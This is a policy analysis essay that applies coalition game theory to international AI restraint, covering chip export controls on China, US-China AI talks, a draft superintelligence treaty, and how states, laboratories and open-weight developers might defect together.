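The closest thing to an AI sanctions coalition is the attempt to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. It tests whether enforcers stay together when the target is a very large customer, although it is not a restraint arrangement, because China never agreed to go without the chips or the machines.

The United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines used to make them since October 2022. It needed other countries to restrict the machines too, because some of the most important ones come from Japan and the Netherlands, where the lithography company ASML is based. Both countries introduced their own controls in 2023. The three countries are like enforcers who must all strike, since China could get much of what it needs from any one that kept selling.

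The disagreement now is over how far the controls should go. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would extend them to the sale and servicing of ASML's immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, which are less advanced than its best. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), allies that did not align their controls within 150 days would face American restrictions on their own companies. In game-theoretic terms, this is a threat to punish enforcers that fail to punish others.

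The Dutch government has opposed the bill without leaving the coalition. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, while lobbying Washington against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). In November it called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister then told parliament that the Netherlands was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill and might consider countermeasures, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters. Pressure meant to hold the enforcers together could start a dispute among them. The bill had not passed by early December.

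American policy on selling chips to China has changed direction several times. The government halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there in return for 25 per cent.

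US approval led to few sales at first. Congressional records show that officials approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). China was also holding them back, and let the first deliveries in only in August, under its own case-by-case licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By 18 November Nvidia had stopped shipping again, after sales of $2.4 billion in the latest quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

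The revenue share resembles a bribe in that the enforcer gets paid only if it lets the chips through, which gives the government a financial reason to approve more of them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals, though that doesn't establish that the money was the reason.

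In other ways the comparison is poor. The payments come from the sellers rather than China, although the sellers may pass some of the cost on to Chinese buyers. The terms were public, so allies could see them and respond. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, which is trivial for the American government and surely far below what it would want for accepting Chinese superintelligence. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so they did not think they were giving up on enforcement. The more worrying effect may be on the Netherlands and Japan, which the United States was asking to give up sales in China while it took a share of its own companies' sales there.

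Smuggling is closer to the secret payments that Ali and Liu describe. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so the gap suggests that servers are passing through other countries. Not all of them contain AI chips, but those shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

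Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without importing them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule in November to close that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than the computing power of roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

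The rule gives data-centre operators something to lose by renting to Chinese customers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects.

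## Which AI powers and firms could defect together

Renting chips to a banned customer takes a willing company and a tolerant government, so an AI restraint arrangement has to deal with firms as well as states. Joint defectors might be the United States and China acting against everyone else, either country with its allies, a government with its own leading laboratory, or several firms in one country. A state might also work with developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that anyone can download and run it.

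There is some evidence about who could build, what the partners could offer each other and how far behind the outsiders are, but nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these cases.

### What the United States and China have agreed

No arrangement yet stops the United States or China from building superintelligence. Their presidents met in Washington in September 2026 but reached no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). They did agree to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese government's version refers only to AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater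 Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, describes the kind of accident the channel might help with. In the spring, according to CNN, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. CNN broke the story two days before negotiators met to prepare the summit, although neither government has linked the two events. The governments have still not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. The American trade representative said chip export controls were not on the agenda.

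The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance (2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

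None of this commits either country to restraint, so the tests can only apply to an arrangement that does not exist yet. But the two governments talk regularly, plan to open a direct channel and have plenty to offer each other. In September China agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and each country promised better tariff terms on $30 billion of the other's goods, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The governments could use deals like these to reward either restraint or a joint defection, though there is no sign that either has suggested a joint defection.

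### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a full draft treaty to which the tests can be applied. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

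The 16-chip limit works much better against one cheat than against many. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. A hundred such clusters working together could do it in under three weeks if splitting the work didn't slow them down. In practice it would slow them considerably, but better methods could reduce the loss, so the draft would also restrict research on distributed training.

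The draft also covers partners who divide the work between countries. No member could fund, host or supply banned research elsewhere, so the ban would still apply if a company in one country hired an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. This partly addresses a concern raised by critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that each partner could take steps too small to provoke a response.

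Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China become frightened enough of superintelligence to lead the coalition, and nearly all other states then follow. They estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years. Coalition members would therefore deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, then try sanctions, and finally disrupt any dangerous project.

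The United States and China, the two leaders, are also the members best placed to defect together. They would initially make up the council that governs the agreement, and they would supply auditors and conduct interviews with researchers in other countries. Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in changing the rules, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. If both countries wanted to build, they might be able to raise the limits without breaking the treaty. Requiring the consent of several other members would make this harder, but would also slow changes when AI advances.

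Members might also leave. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to weigh the danger of a secret project elsewhere against the danger of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries, with much weaker states outside it. The most likely reason for leaving is that an outsider acquires enough chips to catch up. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest-built leading data centre so far took about that long. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements.

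A right to withdraw gives members a lawful way to defect together. Two members could prepare in secret and give notice on the same day, leaving the others four months to respond. Removing the right would not necessarily make restraint safer, because members might then refuse to sign or might cheat.

Finke mentions proposals that would let each member halt the others' AI development by withholding a digital key. If this worked, one loyal member could stop any group of defectors, so only all the members together could break the arrangement. The protection would resemble secret sharing, where a group can do nothing without the missing piece. Members could still try to build data centres that don't need the keys, so someone would have to track every new chip.

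### The United States and China against everyone else

Without such keys, nobody else could easily stop the two superpowers. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori and co-authors, examines what happens if no international agreement prevents dangerous AI. Once AI automates most AI research, the leader's advantage keeps growing. The paper predicts that one superpower will dominate the world, that a losing superpower will attack before it is too late, or that humanity will lose control of AI.

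Amadori and co-authors think smaller countries could do little about it. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers by withholding chips and machines, but the superpowers could probably replace both within a few years. Smaller nuclear powers could threaten war, but they would have trouble drawing a clear red line and could not carry out the threat gradually.

The gains to the United States and China from building together are much less clear. In Roussel and colleagues' model, they never gain by racing together. Suppose the two are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a safe win is worth 1, each expects 0.5 when both pause, because one of them still eventually wins safely. When both race, each expects 0.425 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence. This is less than 0.5 even if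 C is zero.

The result assumes that the two states have nobody else to exploit. At the paper's lower level of technological uncertainty, the harm C has to be about 1.6 before either state would pause if the other did. If both raced at that level of harm, each would expect a payoff of about 0.19. For joint racing to be worthwhile, each would then have to gain more than about 0.3, nearly a third of the value of winning outright, from dominating the rest of the world. Any claim that domination is worth that much to them is an assumption, and no one has good evidence for it.

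A shared project might be safer than a race, since the partners would have less reason to cut corners. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, notes that some supporters of cooperation have suggested a single international superintelligence project. If Washington and Beijing ran such a project, the countries left out might see it as a joint defection, however carefully the partners worked. RAND's model of the race suggests that incentives will favour speed until countries coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the dangers. If each government knew that the other considered superintelligence too dangerous to build, they would have no reason to defect together.

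The partners would also have reason to distrust each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in its exercises, in which players represented companies and governments. A partner that stole the other's work could continue alone. In the three-power example with v at 4, a 25 per cent chance of being overpowered is enough to keep a partner out. But no outsider could offer China or the United States a reward for backing out close to the value of superintelligence. Restraint would therefore fail both the strong and coalition-proof tests if each expected more than 3 from building together after allowing for these risks.

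Suppose a joint project is equally likely to take any time from 3 to 36 months to gain an irreversible lead, and an outsider replies in time if the project takes longer than the outsider's lag. Finke estimates that China is about seven months behind the United States, and by Scher and colleagues' estimate the next country is roughly two years behind. The earlier condition, that the chance of a timely reply be at least (v − 3)/(v − 1), then gives the largest prize that each outsider could deter two partners from seeking.

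| Outsider | Time needed to catch up | Chance of a timely reply | Largest v it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, replying at once | 7 months | 88% | 17.5 |
| China, noticing six months late | 13 months | 70% | 7.6 |
| The next country after both | 24 months | 36% | 4.1 |

The range of 3 to 36 months is invented, so the differences between the rows matter more than the exact figures. A pair made up of the United States and China would have little to fear from any outsider's response. The other responses would also be weaker if a long period of compliance had left the outsiders further behind.

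### One superpower with its allies

A coalition led by the United States would still have to worry about China. US allies could supply money, scientists and, in the case of the Netherlands, machines that a superintelligence project could not easily replace. In return, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a country that commits fully to one superpower's technology could receive guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. These benefits are side payments that countries may accept for ordinary commercial reasons long before anyone proposes building superintelligence.

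Amadori and co-authors call this strategy the "Vassal's Wager" and think it a poor bet. For it to succeed, the superpower has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a ruinous war and then respect its ally's independence. If the ally gives each step an 80 per cent chance once the previous ones have succeeded, the whole plan has a 41 per cent chance. With failure worth 0, the ally would prefer the wager to the 3 it gets from restraint only if success were worth more than 7.3. At 90 per cent for each step, the threshold falls to about 4.6.

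A superpower that defects jointly with an ally is most tempted to betray it at the end, when it no longer needs the ally's help. If the ally expects this betrayal and refuses to help, restraint survives the coalition-proof test. It may also survive the strong test, because a joint defection fails if a necessary partner would lose by it. But an ally's refusal protects restraint only if the superpower needs what that ally supplies, and the United States could probably do without most of its allies.

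Allies could make a superpower's promises more believable. Forethought, a research organisation, discusses holding the United States to a bargain by placing American data centres where other countries could easily attack them, such as in space. It also advises middle powers to keep nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike and to build factories that would complement powerful AI. These measures could protect a middle power from domination, but they could also make joint defection more attractive, because fear of domination is an ally's main reason to refuse. A deterrence arrangement might therefore be safer if superpowers found it hard to make believable promises to their allies.

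China could respond to an American-led project by building its own or by attacking. In Amadori and co-authors' model, a superpower attacks while it still has a chance if it can see that it is losing. The table above suggests that, if China noticed the project early, it could deter the partners from pursuing quite large prizes by building its own, without attacking. The single-defector test also covers the American-led coalition if a modeller treats it as one bloc.

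Middle powers could form coalitions of their own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* recommends that they commit to buying from one another, both inside and outside American-led groups such as Pax Silica. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Adrien Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they develop advanced AI together, on the grounds that countries are open to exploitation if they depend on foreign AI and fall behind if they avoid it. If all these countries had agreed to restraint, such a project would be a defection, but both superpowers would have the means and the motive to stop it.

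Amadori and co-authors have also proposed a coalition of middle powers to prevent superintelligence. Their agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would deny AI hardware to outsiders that crossed agreed lines, escalate together to a full economic embargo, and in extreme cases claim a right to use force in self-defence. Acting together is supposed to spread the harm from retaliation among members. Each superpower would eventually have a reason to join, because joining would isolate the other.

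The plan's obvious weakness is that the United States could make separate deals with its members. Twenty countries might all want the embargo to succeed while each hoped to keep its own exports going. The proposal also depends on starting early, since a superpower that expected total victory within a few years might accept almost any economic loss. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht credits the proposal with honesty about what such a policy would take but sees no way the American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. Leicht seems right that persuasion would fail, but an embargo on chipmaking machines could still slow the United States down without its consent.

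### A government and its own laboratory

The easiest joint defection to arrange might be between a government and a company in its own capital. A state could sign a treaty and publicly ban superintelligence research while helping one laboratory continue it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that states will back any race heavily, by running the project themselves or supporting private companies and giving them the security of a national programme.

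Each partner has something the other needs. The laboratory has the researchers and the models, and the government can offer contracts, electricity, protection from spies and exemption from the law. The government can also hide the work. Scher and colleagues list American powers that could help enforce a ban, including the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions. The government could use the same power to keep a forbidden discovery from foreign inspectors.

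The laboratory might fear that the government would take over the project once it succeeded, and the government might fear that the laboratory would keep control of the AI. These fears would give the other side's enforcers little help unless someone reported the project. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and suggest that states offer whistleblowers money and asylum. If each researcher had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a secret project within a year, a project that employed all 5,000 would almost certainly be exposed in that time, and one that employed 500 would have a 39 per cent chance of exposure.

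A small team would be much safer from informers. The head of Amazon's laboratory for advanced AI said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power to develop a leading model, and a team of 150 would face only a 14 per cent chance that someone informed. That figure treats each member's chance of informing as independent, but in practice one report could encourage others, and a government could choose people it trusted. The parties to an arrangement that relied on informers would still want to know where those few researchers were.

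Other states can treat this pair as a single defector, because they can punish the government that allowed the project. The single-defector test then gives the right answer if the punishment outweighs what both partners gain. It may give the wrong answer if the leaders who approve the project receive much of the benefit and little of the harm. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party facing an election may not choose what is best for the country in the long run. A threat to the whole nation could fail to deter the few people who decide.

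### Several firms in one country

Firms differ from states because a government can license their work, inspect their data centres, order them to stop or take them over. In the three-power example, each power that defects leaves one fewer to enforce restraint, but if four laboratories defect together, the police and the courts are as strong as before. Restraint can therefore withstand coalitions among firms that it could not withstand among states.

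Deterring firms from defecting together depends on the government being willing to act against all of them. Suppose the government values stopping a forbidden project at 3 and loses 1 in taxes, jobs and military software for each laboratory it closes. It gains by closing one or two laboratories but loses by closing four. The firms might therefore bring in enough partners to become too important to close. The government could avoid some of these losses by taking the laboratories over, but an American president might need new legislation to do so. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress.

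Firms can also pay one another more easily than states can. They can use cash, shares, licences or discounted computing power, and two firms can merge, which turns their joint deviation into an ordinary decision by one company. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to start helping it. The promise was meant to reduce the danger of a race, but under a ban on such AI it would be a plan for two firms to defect together.

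Antitrust law may make it riskier for competing AI firms to restrain themselves together than to build together, unless the government imposes the restraint itself. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States, and a pact among laboratories to stop training larger models could break it, even if the pact were meant to protect the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding to protect public safety. A 1984 law treats joint research more leniently. Courts must weigh its benefits, and ventures that notify the authorities face smaller damages.

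Cartel-style leniency could help split such a coalition. A firm that reported its partners could keep its licence while the others lost theirs, and if the licence was worth more than its share of the joint project, restraint would pass the coalition-proof test. The offer would be less tempting to a firm that expected superintelligence to put it beyond the government's reach. Regulators would do better to act while the partners still depended on banks, power suppliers and the local police.

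None of this works across borders without another government's help. If two laboratories in different countries defected together, each government might wait for the other to act first, and the case would start to resemble a joint defection by the two states.

### A state and open-weight developers

A state that is behind in AI might gain by helping companies give their models away. Programmers elsewhere could improve the models, which might narrow the gap with the leaders. Free models can also win users abroad. Huxiu reports that Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, now handle about three times as much text as American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use many companies' models. A year earlier, American models had about three-quarters of the usage.

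The state could pay the developers with chips, money or cheap electricity. Either partner could later change its mind. A developer that took the lead might start charging for its best model, and a government might order the company to keep that model secret for the army. But neither could recall a model that people had already downloaded, so a late betrayal would not restore the arrangement.

Open publication would cause particular problems for a treaty that controls training. Scher and colleagues note that once somebody has trained a dangerous AI, governments must control its use as well. They also estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of three each year. If the methods kept improving at that rate and everybody could read about them, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations now would need only 10²² in just over four years, and its developers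 would no longer need anyone's permission to train it.

Outsiders could respond by copying the model. In the three-power example, a release that let everyone build would leave each power with 1, less than the 3 from restraint, so a farsighted state would not sponsor the release unless it expected to lose anyway. But a power that two rivals had already shut out would gain by going from 0 to 1. If it had enough chips to run them, open models could let it respond faster to a joint defection, and this prospect might deter the two rivals from defecting. A state that felt certain of being shut out later might release a model too early and destroy an arrangement that would otherwise have lasted.

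### The five coalitions compared

In the first table, D marks an input supported by documentary evidence and A marks an assumption. Evidence that partners already exchange something does not show that they would accept it in return for defecting.

| Coalition | Joint gain | Side payments | Temptation to betray | Outsiders' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Dominance over everyone else (A) | Tariff cuts and purchases (D) | Stealing or seizing the project (A) | Withholding machines (A); building about two years later (A) |
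| Superpower and allies | A lead over the other superpower (A) | Access, security and lower costs (D) | Abandoning the allies after success (A) | Building, from about seven months behind (D); attacking (A) |
| Government and laboratory | Military power and profit (A) | Contracts and legal protection (A) | A government takeover, or informers (A) | Sabotage or sanctions (A) |
| Several firms | Pooled chips and research (A) | Cash, shares and licences (A) | Reporting partners in return for leniency (A) | Inspection, closure or takeover (A) |
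| State and open-weight developers | More users (D); a smaller gap with the leaders (A) | Chips, money and electricity (A) | Keeping the best model secret (A) | Copying the model (D); restricting chips (D) |

The second table gives the conditions under which restraint would withstand each coalition.

| Coalition | Single-defector test | Strong equilibrium | Coalition-proof equilibrium | Farsighted stability |
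|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Does not consider it | Only if v is 3 or less | Also if one would back out | Only if v is about 4 or less |
| Superpower and allies | If the threat can stop the whole bloc | If a necessary ally would lose | Also if a necessary ally would back out | If the rival notices early and v is below about 17 |
| Government and laboratory | If the threat deters the people who decide | If one partner would lose, even after side payments | Also if one would back out | If other states notice in time |
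| Several firms | Does not consider it | If the government would close them all | Also if leniency is worth more than the project | If the government acts in time |
| State and open-weight developers | If it deters each release | If the state or the developer would lose | Also if one would back out before release | If the state does not expect to be shut out |

No study from 2026 appears to have applied strong or coalition-proof equilibrium to AI agreements. Liu and colleagues provide general theory. Roussel and colleagues leave games with more than two states, and the contests inside each state, to future work, but they expect additional players to make a pause rational in fewer cases. A first model might include the American and Chinese governments and two laboratories in each country. Those six players could form 57 coalitions of two or more, few enough for a modeller to examine one by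 one. Some of the most dangerous might combine a government in one country with a laboratory in the other.
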